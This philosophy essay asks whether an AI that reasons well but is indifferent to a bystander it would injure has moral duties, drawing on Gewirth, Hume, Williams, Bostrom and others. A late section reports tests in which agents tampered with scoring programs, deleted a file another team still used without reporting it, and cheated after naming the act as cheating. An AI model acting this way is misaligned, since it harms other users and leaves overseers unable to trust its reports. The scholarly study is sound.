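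Beyleveld has an argument of this kind. The robot cannot be certain that the bystander chooses purposes, as opposed to merely behaving as if they did. If it treats an agent as a mere thing, it violates the Principle of Generic Consistency. If it treats a mere thing as an agent, it does not. So it should treat apparent agents as agents. This works well in the two-route case, where caution costs a few minutes. But caution can be expensive for others, for example if the robot makes a detour round a mannequin while a patient waits for medicine. And it would not help us with a machine that found human behaviour too slow or simple to look like agency at all. (Beings that don't appear to be agents, such as babies, need separate treatment.)

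A second difficulty is that the AGI might understand the proof and still tolerate contradicting itself. Kornai says that we think "I know I shouldn't, but" with every slice of cheesecake, and admits that the pain of contradiction is usually mild. His main hope is that machines that accept Gewirth's argument will also reason better than those that don't, and so may become powerful enough to restrain them. To guarantee this, someone would have to prove that no system of logic can outperform the one used in Gewirth's argument without also yielding his conclusion. Kornai calls his remarks on the subject speculative, and human history gives little reason to think that hypocrites are always at a disadvantage.

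Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, are more optimistic. They argue that it is safer to base an AI's ethics on its rationality than on imposed human values, because those values may wear off as the AI develops, whereas its rationality can only increase. They leave open whether an AI should be controlled by reason or by "passions", meaning whatever drives its designers have built in. They want to test different designs in a sandbox where the systems can only prove theorems. Such a test could show that a system can derive Gewirth's principle, but not that it would follow the principle while, for example, delivering a parcel on a street with a drive to be quick. They acknowledge that much of their proposal is still a research plan.

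Finally, Gewirth's first five steps all begin with "I" or "my", and a loose coalition of AIs might deny that it is a single "I". One process might optimize for speed while another plans routes, and there might be no process that treats the delivery as its own purpose. Kornai observes that engineers have done little work on systems whose processes have inconsistent goals, let alone on systems that deny the existence of processes they run. This is a smaller problem for the delivery robot, which must settle on one route, than for a network with no such decision point. In that network, there might be no agent to have the duty.

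### The proof in Isabelle/HOL

Kornai called for a formal proof in 2014. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) supplied one in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. They published it in October 2018 and added a stronger theorem in April 2019; the current version dates from February 2026. The weaker theorem is that "I have a right to my freedom and well-being" is true from each agent's own standpoint. The stronger one is that, from each agent's standpoint, *every* agent has this right.

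In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) print the proof line by line and report that an ordinary laptop can check it in under a second. AI systems that prove famous conjectures should be able to follow it easily. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose Gewirth's theory to show that software can reason about a complicated ethical theory without oversimplifying it, not to defend the theory.

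Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combine a logic of obligation with David Kaplan's logic of words like "I" and "here". The sentence "I am here" is true whoever says it, although "here" refers to a different place for each speaker. They use this kind of truth, which holds from every speaker's standpoint, to represent what Gewirth called dialectical necessity. In what follows, "necessarily good for me" means good for me from every such standpoint.

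Gewirth's stated premises were not enough for the proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add several more:

- *Agency is essential to its bearer.* If something is an agent, it is an agent from every standpoint.
- *What is necessarily good for an agent ought to be.* If something is possible, then it ought to be the case, given that it is necessarily good for some agent.
- *"Ought" implies "ought to be able to".* If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be an open possibility. The familiar principle that "ought" implies "can" was too weak.
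- *Interference closes off a possibility.* Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if, and only if, that state is not an open possibility.

Under their definition, an agent has a right to something if and only if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with the agent's having it.

The disputed part of the argument is now quite short. Let *F* stand for "I have my freedom and well-being", and let *O*( ) mean "it ought to be the case that". Steps (1) to (4) establish that *F* is necessarily good for me. The rest goes as follows:

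1. *O*(*F*), because what is necessarily good for an agent ought to be.
2. *O*(*F* is an open possibility), because "ought" implies "ought to be able to".
3. *O*(nobody interferes with *F*), because interference and open possibility exclude each other.
4. I have a right to *F*, by the definition of a right.

The proof also assumes that *F* is possible but not guaranteed, because in this logic nothing can be obligatory if it is impossible or bound to happen.

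Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use the premise that agency is essential to derive that anyone who counts as an agent from their own standpoint also counts as one from everybody else's. This assumes away Kornai's worry about machines that fail to recognise human agents. But an actual robot would have to work out from its sensor data whether the thing in its path was an agent.

### What the check does not settle

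Isabelle shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows from these premises, but not that a robot has to accept them. This matters because the premises now contain the most controversial part of Gewirth's argument.

The main problem is how the formal version treats obligation, written *O*. Goodness is always goodness *for* some agent, but obligation is not relative to anyone. So the robot starts by thinking that its freedom is good for itself and concludes that its freedom ought to exist. An egoist would conclude only, "For the sake of my own purposes, I ought to protect my freedom," which places no obligation on anyone else. The formal proof cannot express this difference because it uses one kind of obligation for both an agent's prudential "ought" and everyone else's duties. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that their premise is the weakest they could find, since it applies only to what is necessarily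 good for an agent. That limits which goods generate obligations, but it does not explain why my goods should create obligations for you.

The premise about interference contains a similar hidden step. If a landslide buries the robot, its freedom is no longer an open possibility, so the premise implies that *somebody* has interfered with it, even though the cause was a landslide. The proof relies on this equivalence to get from a claim about the robot's circumstances, "it ought to be possible for me to be free", to a demand on other people, "nobody ought to interfere with my freedom". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also needed this premise in a stronger form than the others, and report that with a weaker form their software could neither prove nor refute the theorem.

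They checked that their premises are consistent by having another program, Nitpick, search for a small imaginary situation in which all of them are true. It found one with two possible worlds and a single individual. This proves consistency, because contradictory premises could not all be true in any situation. But with only one individual, there is nobody else to have duties, and the individual's right amounts to a requirement not to interfere with itself. The check does not show whether the premises are plausible for a robot and a bystander whose purposes conflict.

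Premises can also be consistent when one of them is mistaken. The 2026 version states the second added premise as a *conditional obligation*: given that something is necessarily good for an agent, it ought to be. In this logic, a conditional obligation is false if its condition could not be true. Whether something is necessarily good for an agent doesn't vary between possible worlds, so if it is false in one, it is false in all. Because the premise covers everything possible, it can be true only if everything possible is necessarily good for everyone, including the loss of one's freedom and well-being. By the same four steps, everyone has a right to *lose* their freedom and well-being, whether or not they act for purposes. Nitpick finds no contradiction here because the logic allows conflicting obligations. This is easy to repair. If the premise were "if something is possible and necessarily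 good for an agent, then it ought to be", the proof would still work and this result would no longer follow. But the repaired premise would still take us from what is good for one agent to what ought to be the case for everyone.

### Needing something and having a right to it

Critics of Gewirth found this gap long before anyone formalised the argument. A goalkeeper needs the other team's strikers to miss. She will do everything the rules allow to stop them scoring, but she doesn't think they ought to miss, or that she has a right to have them miss. Similarly, the robot needs people to leave its battery alone. It may lock the battery compartment and avoid suspicious passers-by without believing anyone has a duty to it.

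Bernard Williams developed this objection in the 1980s, and Beyleveld reports it in detail. Williams agrees that because I need freedom, I have reason to resist anyone who tries to take it away. But he argues that my needs do not automatically give other people reasons. It does not help to point out that I cannot *grant* others a right to take my freedom, because I might refuse to say anything about rights at all. Williams adds that if wanting freedom gave me a right to it, wanting anything else should too, so the robot would have a right to deliver its parcel by noon if it wanted to.

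Williams accepts the later part of the argument, that if being an agent were enough to give the robot a right, it would be enough to give the bystander one too. But he denies that the robot has to claim a right at all.

Beyleveld agrees with all of this, but says that Williams is attacking an argument Williams constructed himself. In Beyleveld's version, the robot's needs determine only *what* it must claim rights to. It must claim rights at all because it cannot reject the Principle of Hypothetical Imperatives without misunderstanding what it is to be an agent. This principle commits it to "I ought to defend my freedom and well-being", and it cannot do so if somebody else prevents it. So, Beyleveld argues, it must also hold that other people ought not to interfere.

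The reply explains why the robot cannot give up its commitment, but not why the commitment concerns anyone else. The rule that the robot cannot reject is about its own conduct. If it needs a passer-by to keep away from its battery, the rule requires it to make sure that they do, perhaps by fitting a better lock, but the robot can follow this rule without thinking that the passer-by has a duty to keep away.

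Beyleveld's second line of argument doesn't depend on the robot first claiming a right. In *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, he distinguishes two ways in which a commitment can be universal. It is *distributively* universal if every agent must accept it for itself, so the robot and the bystander each ought to defend their own freedom. It is *collectively* universal if every agent must also treat others' commitments as binding on itself. Beyleveld says the distributive claim is uncontroversial and the collective one is "highly contested". Gewirth's argument depends on the collective claim. A tenant can accept a distributive commitment, that each tenant ought to pay their own rent, without concluding that she ought to pay her neighbour's.

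One of Beyleveld's arguments for the collective claim starts from the robot's need for the bystander not to interfere with what it must think it ought to do. The robot must therefore hold that the bystander ought not to interfere. But the bystander has a similar commitment, which they cannot reject either. The robot cannot sensibly demand that they act against it, because only agents can receive demands, and complying with this one would mean denying that they were an agent. The robot must therefore respect the bystander's commitment as well as its own. The later steps may well be sound, but the argument starts by moving from "I need you not to interfere" to "you ought not to interfere", which is the step that Williams rejects. A robot that simply steered round people or pushed past them, without demanding anything, would never have to consider which demands made sense.

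Beyleveld also considers the objection that the robot reasons only as the particular agent it is, with its own purposes, and so has no reason to say anything about agents in general. He replies that it cannot understand itself as this particular agent without understanding that it is an agent, a member of a kind to which others could belong. This seems right, and it rules out a robot that cannot imagine other agents. But the tenant also knows that she belongs to a kind, so this knowledge does not distinguish the robot's case from hers.

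Part of Gewirth's argument would still hold if the collective claim failed. Beyleveld points out that anyone who already believes in treating all agents with equal concern and respect would still have to accept the Principle of Generic Consistency. They must regard their own freedom and well-being as worth defending, and impartiality requires them to treat other people's in the same way. So a robot trained to be impartial could reason its way to a duty not to injure the bystander, which could be useful to engineers. But a robot without that training could reason just as well and never reach the conclusion.

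### Beyleveld's answer to Enoch

Even if a defender of Gewirth could show that an agent's needs give rise to rights, the robot might still ask, like Enoch's shmagent, why it should care about being an agent.

For Beyleveld, an agent is anything that is able and disposed to pursue purposes voluntarily. He argues that agents must accept moral principles if they are to understand what they are, whereas Korsgaard makes accepting such principles part of what agency is. A shmagent, as Enoch describes it, also pursues purposes voluntarily, so it is an agent whatever it calls itself, and it has all of an agent's commitments. If it rejects them, it implies that it isn't an agent. But then it can't be a shmagent either, so it can't claim to be exempt because it is one.

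Enoch could ask why the robot should care about *understanding* itself. Beyleveld answers that this question cannot coherently arise, because only an agent can ask for reasons to act, and a robot that rejects the commitments it must hold as an agent implies that it is not one. He notes with some irony that in 2011 Enoch was willing to consider Beyleveld's own view, that caring about self-understanding is just what it is to have a reason.

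This is a good answer to a robot that asks for a reason, but it does not stop a robot that drives on without asking. Millard Shumaker complained in 1979 that Gewirth gives agents a reason to comply only if the pain of contradicting themselves is certain to deter them. Beyleveld rejects the underlying assumption that a principle cannot bind someone it fails to motivate. An agent is still an agent even if it denies being one. Beyleveld can therefore explain bad action more easily than Korsgaard can. The robot on the short route is as much an agent as the robot on the long one, and it would be acting wrongly if all of Gewirth's steps were sound.

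## Reasoning well without caring about others

The same imaginary robot is a problem for the arguments of Kant, Korsgaard and Gewirth. It reasons well and knows that the short route will injure the bystander, but it doesn't care. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) thought that such an agent need not have made any mistake in its reasoning. If he was right, the strong reading fails, because the robot can take the short route without reasoning badly. It might still have a duty, depending on whether duties require a supporting motive in the agent.

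### Hume on what reason can do

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume says reason has two uses, working out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and discovering facts, especially about what causes what. He thinks neither kind of discovery by itself moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and if he wanted nothing that depended on the total, knowing it would not change what he did.

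Hume also argues that desires cannot be true or false. My belief that a street is empty is false if the street isn't empty, but my wish to get across town quickly doesn't describe anything, so it can't be false. We can call the wish unreasonable only indirectly, when it depends on a false belief, such as that someone is waiting at the other end. Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He wasn't recommending this preference. He thought that we condemn it because of how we feel about it.

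The two-route case shows what he had in mind. Suppose that the short route takes 10 minutes and the long one 14, and that the robot scores each route like this:

score = −(minutes taken) − *w* × (people injured)

The weight *w* is the number of minutes the robot would give up to spare one person an injury. The short route scores −10 − *w* and the long route scores −14, so the robot takes the short route whenever *w* is less than 4. The long route scores far higher if *w* is 1,000, and the short route scores four points higher if *w* is 0.

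The second robot has true beliefs about the streets, knows that the bystander will get hurt, subtracts correctly and picks the higher score. A faster processor would only get it to the same answer sooner. Now suppose that an injury might bring the police and delay the robot by 20 minutes. The long route becomes better if the chance of this is above one in five. But better instrumental reasoning could make the bystander less safe, because a cleverer robot might find a short route without cameras, where the chance of the delay is one in twenty and the expected time is only 11 minutes.

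Hume would reject the objection that setting *w* to 0 is itself the mistake, because *w* measures how much the robot cares about the bystander, and only beliefs can be mistaken.

Hume's position is less secure than it looks. Korsgaard argued in 1997 that a follower of Hume has trouble explaining even why the robot *ought* to pick the higher score. The rule "take the means to your ends" is not a desire, so if rationality requires us to follow it, at least one requirement of rationality doesn't come from a desire. A Humean can reply that an agent that never took the means to an end wouldn't have that end at all. But an agent can have an end and still fail to act on it once, as when a man who wants to keep his teeth skips the dentist out of laziness, and that failure is a mistake. Still, a rule about means doesn't require the robot to give the bystander any weight.

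### Williams on reasons and motives

Bernard Williams, who rejected Gewirth's argument, also developed Hume's view of motivation into a view about normative reasons. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he holds that all reasons for action are *internal*, meaning that a person has a reason to do something only if they could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from motives they already have. These motives include loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as well as desires, and sound deliberation corrects mistakes of fact. If a man wants a gin and tonic and his glass actually contains petrol, he has no reason to drink it, even though he thinks he does.

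An *external* reason would be one that an agent has whatever its motives are. Williams argues that there are none:

1. If something is a reason for an agent, the agent must be able to act for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain the act.
2. Nothing explains an intentional act unless it connects with something that motivates the agent.
3. An external reason could therefore explain an act only if the agent came to believe in it and acquired a new motive as a result.
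4. To acquire this motive rationally, the agent would have to reach it by deliberating correctly. But deliberation starts from existing motives, and in this case none of them leads there.
5. So whatever changed the agent's mind, such as a moving speech or a threat, it wasn't the recognition of an external reason through deliberation.

If the robot cares only about saving time, nothing we tell it about the bystander's pain, job or children will matter to it. Williams describes a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive that would make him care about her suffering. Williams thinks we can call this man cruel and selfish but cannot truthfully say that he has a reason to treat her better.

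Critics have concentrated on the fourth step. Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that if pure reason can move us, as Kant believed, then every rational agent can already be moved by it, and Williams's test excludes nothing that Kant wanted. So the argument needs an independent case that reason cannot produce motives. John McDowell objected in 1995 that someone may come to see a reason through upbringing or sudden conversion rather than deliberation, and that the reason may still have been there all along. Similarly, a person can learn to hear what is good in a difficult piece of music without inferring it from what they used to like.

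Even if Williams is right about reasons, the robot may still have a duty. The conclusion that it has none also requires the premise that anyone who has a duty has a reason to fulfil it. Moral rationalists accept this premise, but others do not.

### Foot and the rules of etiquette

In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Philippa Foot questioned whether morality gives everyone a reason to follow it. Kant had noticed that a moral "ought" still applies to someone who stops caring about morality. Foot answered that the same is true of etiquette. Its rules may require guests to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if they think the rule is silly. Yet those guests may have no reason to comply. So a rule can apply to people whatever they want without giving them all a reason to follow it. On this view, someone who rejects morality may be a villain without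 being inconsistent. Foot compared people who care about justice to volunteers in an army rather than conscripts.

On Foot's 1972 view, morality binds only those who care, if "binds" means "gives a reason to". But Foot did not think that indifference makes cruelty permissible. Her view allows us to say that the indifferent robot acts wrongly when it takes the short route, much as the guest is rude. It does not guarantee that the robot has any reason to avoid acting wrongly. The bystander, lying in the road with a broken leg, would probably feel that the complaint against the robot amounts to more than this.

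Foot later changed her mind, and in *Natural Goodness* (2001) she compared a person who disregards others to a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. She argued that each is defective as a member of its species, and that for humans, acting well includes recognising reasons to be just. On this view even a selfish human has those reasons, but they depend on how human beings live. A robot doesn't belong to a species with a natural way of life, and if we judged robots by the purposes their makers gave them, a ruthless delivery robot might count as an excellent one.

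### A coherent Caligula

Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer, is a harder case than a selfish human. He has no false beliefs and no other values that conflict with this one. Sharon Street, in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), accepts that he would have most reason to torture people. She thinks an agent's reasons depend on what follows from its own values once its errors of fact and logic are corrected, and correcting them would not change what Caligula wants.

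Street makes this easier to accept by stressing how strange a Caligula with no attachments that conflicted with his cruelty would have to be. The historical Caligula presumably had human attachments, and his cruelty may well have conflicted with them. Someone without that conflict would be more like an alien, and it is less surprising that an alien's reasons should differ from ours. We could also still lock him up to protect ourselves, even if we found no flaw in his reasoning.

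This is some comfort as long as everyone we deal with is human. But a machine could be much more like the coherent Caligula than the real emperor was, at least in having one overriding aim and no affection that conflicts with it. If Street is right, we may be wrong to say that a robot whose only aim is to be quick is failing to respond to its reasons.

### What the orthogonality thesis threatens

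Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) extends this possibility to artificial minds in the orthogonality thesis, the claim about intelligence and goals that Kornai hoped to defeat. The thesis concerns *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake. A superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

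Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at instrumental reasoning. Hume's theory that beliefs alone don't motivate action supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the thesis could be true without it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or a very intelligent machine might never acquire them. There might also be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a superb planner could still lack the faculty needed to understand them.

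If the orthogonality thesis is true, we cannot count on a thinking robot to be compliant and spare the bystander just because it is intelligent. It does not follow that the robot is not bound to spare the bystander. Some embezzlers are brilliant, and nobody concludes that they are permitted to embezzle. Bostrom is concerned with what different kinds of system would do, and sets aside whether their behaviour would be morally justifiable.

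A Kantian could defend even the strong reading by saying that the sand-counter is highly intelligent but not fully rational. Bostrom's definition allows this, but the Kantian then has to explain what the machine's reasoning lacks.

On the weak reading, it matters *why* the robot gives the bystander no weight. One robot might be capable of reflective reasoning, and so able to raise *w*, but never reflect because its deliveries are going well. Another might only be able to plan, like the bear that steals food from campers. Both fit the orthogonality thesis, but on the weak reading only the first has a duty not to harm.

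The first robot's lack of a motive to raise *w* doesn't make it unable to do so. A rich man who doesn't care about his creditors can still pay them. The objection that the robot can't raise *w* would be much stronger if the engineers had stored *w* where none of the robot's conclusions could change it.

### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Some philosophers expect high intelligence to lead to good goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that because humans can ask whether their goals make sense, a machine that surpassed us at every kind of thinking could too. It should then notice that counting sand is not worth a lifetime's effort.

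Peter Railton proposed in 2020 that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. He hypothesized that proper sensitivity to evidence and proper sensitivity to what matters ethically develop from a common root. If so, engineers could not easily remove a generally intelligent machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. Railton draws partly on evidence about psychopathy. He claims only that moral sensitivity might be a deep feature of a superintelligence, not that an amoral one is impossible, so his view is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

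There is also an argument from metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) attributes it to Olle Häggström and reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence could know them, and so would.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
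4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to act morally.

The third premise, *moral internalism*, concerns what follows from making a moral judgement. It differs from Williams's internalism, which concerns what it takes to have a reason. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the first premise, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

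The online essay *the domain of orthogonality* argues against Bostrom that if moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, they would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. They would do so only if very good planners must come to understand these truths, and Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't guarantee that.

Dung replies to Railton, Müller and Cannon that the orthogonality thesis concerns what an agent wants, not how well it can think about ethics. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider this goal, but it would usually have no motive to change it, because a machine that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer of them. Similarly, raising the delivery robot's *w* to 1,000 would add four minutes to today's journey, so the change is a loss by its present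 scoring.

Dung notes that humans seem to revise their final goals, but our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we rarely give up. Or perhaps machines are different. In reinforcement learning, developers supply a *reward function*, a rule that assigns points to what a system does. Training makes the system better at earning points. Dung mentions video game systems that skilfully but pointlessly learned to move in circles forever because this collected rewards. Dung leaves open whether developers could use an arbitrary reward function to train a system to handle many complex tasks in the real world, so Railton could still be right about more general intelligence.

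This part of Dung's case works only if nothing can motivate a machine unless it serves a goal the machine already has. Hume believed something close to this, and the philosophers on the other side deny it. If recognising that an injury matters can itself produce a motive, the robot doesn't need a prior goal to make it revise *w*.

Dung's reply to the argument from metaethics doesn't have this limitation. A professor might give excellent moral advice and never be moved by it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't making sincere moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. Likewise, internalism allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the statement wasn't a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

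This seems right about compliance, but it complicates the question of duty. If the indifferent robot cannot make moral judgements, it may lack the concepts that the weak reading requires, and so may have no duty. If it can make them but doesn't, it still has the duty. Internalism alone doesn't settle which is true of a given machine.

Wright and Sparks (2023) argue in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that a machine isn't really intelligent, however efficient it is, if it doesn't do what there is good normative reason to do. By this standard, the indifferent robot isn't intelligent. We could use the word this way, but we would then need another word for what the robot is good at, and the bystander would be in the same danger. More usefully, Wright and Sparks also propose that designers build machines that reason about which ends are good, as well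 as how to achieve the ends people give them.

### Skill and conduct in present systems

Recent tests give some idea of how loosely skill and conduct are connected in actual machines. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

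Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Yet Plumb (2026), in *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*, reports that the Gemini model did better than many larger models on a programming test. So a system can be very good at reaching goals and still often reach them in ways it shouldn't.

The figures are consistent with a link between skill and conduct. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models, and Railton might find that encouraging. But the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, found no clear trend in its own tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it at least sometimes, and suggests that training methods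 matter a great deal, as well as capability. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of their 475 runs.

These rates measure compliance, not whether the models have duties. A model that never cheated might still have no duties, and one that often cheated might be violating duties or might have none. In the most suggestive cases, reported by AISI, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took the action. This looks like recognising a reason and ignoring it, but a model can write the word "cheating" without treating the rule as a reason, and AISI adds that some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

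### The injury as the reason

Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon deny that an agent's reasons have to come from its motives. They think that facts about the world give us reasons, and that our desires are often responses to those facts. Parfit argues for this in *On What Matters* (2011) with a case about pain. Suppose I know that something will cause me agony next week, and after thinking it over carefully I still have no desire to avoid it, even as a means to something else. If reasons depended on desires in the way Hume thought, I would have no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit finds this incredible, because he thinks that what agony is like gives me a reason to avoid it, whatever I now want.

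Bostrom quotes an earlier example from Parfit about a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He plans well and knows that he will suffer as much on Tuesday as he would on Wednesday. Parfit thinks the man's preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that the man need not be unintelligent. Street defends him, as long as his values are coherent.

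Scanlon gives a similar reply to Williams in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Williams was willing to call the bad husband cruel and inconsiderate. Scanlon answers that calling someone inconsiderate is saying that he fails to respond to considerations that are reasons for him. It would be odd to add that his failure to respond to them means they are not reasons for him.

In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon treats a reason as a relation between a fact, an agent, the agent's circumstances and an act. In the two-route case, the fact that the bystander will suffer an injury counts in favour of taking the long route. The robot has to be able to recognise and respond to reasons, but the relation does not require it to care about the bystander already. This fits the weak reading, in which reasoning is the enabling condition and the injury is the ground.

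For Hume, *w* measures how much the robot cares, but a realist thinks there is a fact about how much an injury matters compared with a few minutes. On this view, a robot that sets *w* to 0 gets that fact wrong, and its answer is bad even if its arithmetic is perfect.

This account avoids the steps that caused Korsgaard and Gewirth the most trouble, because it doesn't try to derive the bystander's importance from the importance the robot gives itself. But it assumes that the injury matters, so it can't achieve their ambition of persuading a robot that denies this. Having a reason also isn't the same as having a duty, since I have a reason to read a good novel but no duty to read it. Scanlon uses a contract theory to get from reasons to duties. If avoiding the injury would only cause a few minutes' delay, the reason is strong enough to create a duty on most moral theories.

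### Mackie's doubt

J. L. Mackie thought there were no such reasons. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. They would have to guide and motivate anyone who knew about them, and we would need a special faculty to detect them. Mackie also asked how a natural fact is connected with a moral one. We say that an act is wrong because it is cruel, but we never observe anything that corresponds to this "because". He concluded that ordinary moral judgements are false because they include a claim to objective authority, which nothing has.

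If he was right, the robot has no objective duty to spare the bystander, and no human courier has one either. His doubt therefore doesn't support the view that people have duties but thinking machines don't.

Realists reply that Mackie misunderstood what kind of thing moral truths would be. Scanlon compares truths about reasons to truths about numbers, which we discover through mathematical reasoning rather than by encountering numbers in the world or detecting them with a special organ. Realists can also drop the claim that moral truths automatically motivate anyone who knows them. An agent could then know that the injury is a reason against the short route and still take it. This makes such reasons less mysterious, but realists must then accept that knowing about them doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on them.

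Another reply to Mackie's argument compares moral reasons with reasons for belief. Fresh footprints in the snow are a reason to believe that somebody has walked past, even for a person who would rather not believe it. Like the moral reasons Mackie rejects, this reason holds whatever we want, and nobody has observed the connection that makes the footprints a reason. Someone who rejects all such reasons can hardly tell us that we ought to accept Mackie's argument. A critic may answer that reasons for belief only reflect an interest in truth, or that they differ from moral reasons in some other way. But the comparison shows that a robot that navigates by evidence already relies on reasons that don't seem to depend on its goals.

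People who reason carefully about mathematics usually end up agreeing. Street's best-known objection to realism is that we have no similar grounds for confidence in ethics. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this kind of objection with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you should no longer trust it. Street argues that natural selection largely shaped our values, and that knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths.

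The objection seems even stronger against a robot, since its developers could have chosen to reward something else. If they trained it to treat injuries as important, that training may look just like the pill. But some values may be more vulnerable to the objection than others. Dale and Saad mention an argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer that evolution undermines our egoistic values but not the value of universal benevolence. The robot's desire to save time also came from training, so if it stops trusting its concern for the bystander for that reason, it should also stop trusting the thought that a few minutes are worth saving.

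## Whether a moral agent needs feeling

People with psychopathy are the closest human equivalent to a robot that reasons well and doesn't care about the bystander. Signs of this personality disorder include shallow emotions, manipulativeness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy or remorse. Clinicians usually diagnose it with a checklist devised by the psychologist Robert Hare. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Revisiting ‘The Psychopath Test’*, an average person would score 5 or 6, and people who score 25 to 30 or higher receive the diagnosis.

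In *Without Conscience* (1993), Hare describes a high-scoring man who was walking to a party when he decided to buy some beer. He had left his wallet at home, six or seven blocks away, and didn't want to go back for it, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. Like the robot on the short route, he hurt somebody to save a few minutes. If his lack of feeling means he had no duty to spare the attendant, a machine without feelings may have no duty to spare the bystander.

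### The argument from psychopathy

The philosopher Shaun Nichols used such people in 2002 to argue against moral rationalism. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If moral judgement came from reason alone, anyone who reasoned normally would make normal moral judgements.
2. People with psychopathy reason normally.
3. They do not make normal moral judgements.
4. So moral judgement does not come from reason alone.
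5. What sets these people apart is a weak emotional response to other people's suffering. So moral judgement depends at least partly on emotion.

This is an argument about how people make moral judgements, whereas Kant and Gewirth argued about what reason requires. They could reply that people often fail to draw conclusions that reason supports. But they also held that any rational agent *can* recognise what morality requires, so someone who reasoned perfectly and still couldn't recognise it would be a counterexample.

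In *Michael Smith, Rationalism, And The Moral Psychology Of Psychopathy*, Zarpentine separates two rationalist claims. The conceptual claim is that by a moral requirement we mean something that reason requires. The substantive claim is that reason does require such things of us. If somebody could be perfectly rational and indifferent to morality, that would count against the substantive claim. Anyone who still held the conceptual claim would then have to conclude that there are no moral truths, and Zarpentine thinks it would be better to give up rationalism. The argument depends on whether people with psychopathy are in fact both rational and indifferent to morality.

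### Rules that no teacher can suspend

The main evidence for the third premise comes from the *moral/conventional task*, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes it in detail. An experimenter tells a child about someone who hits a classmate and someone who wears pyjamas to school, and asks whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at a school with no rule against it. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong and that the pyjamas would be fine. When asked why, they mention the harm to the victim in the first case and rules or customs in the second.

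Turiel took part of this test from Gewirth, who held that people cannot escape a moral obligation by appealing to an institution's practices, and this is why the task bears on duty. Suppose a robot thinks injuring pedestrians is merely against company policy. If the company suspends the policy, the robot will see nothing wrong with the short route, because it has understood a rule but not a categorical duty. Semler thinks that having moral concepts plausibly involves at least being able to tell moral norms from conventional ones. If people need emotion to do this, a machine without emotions might lack the concepts that the weak reading requires.

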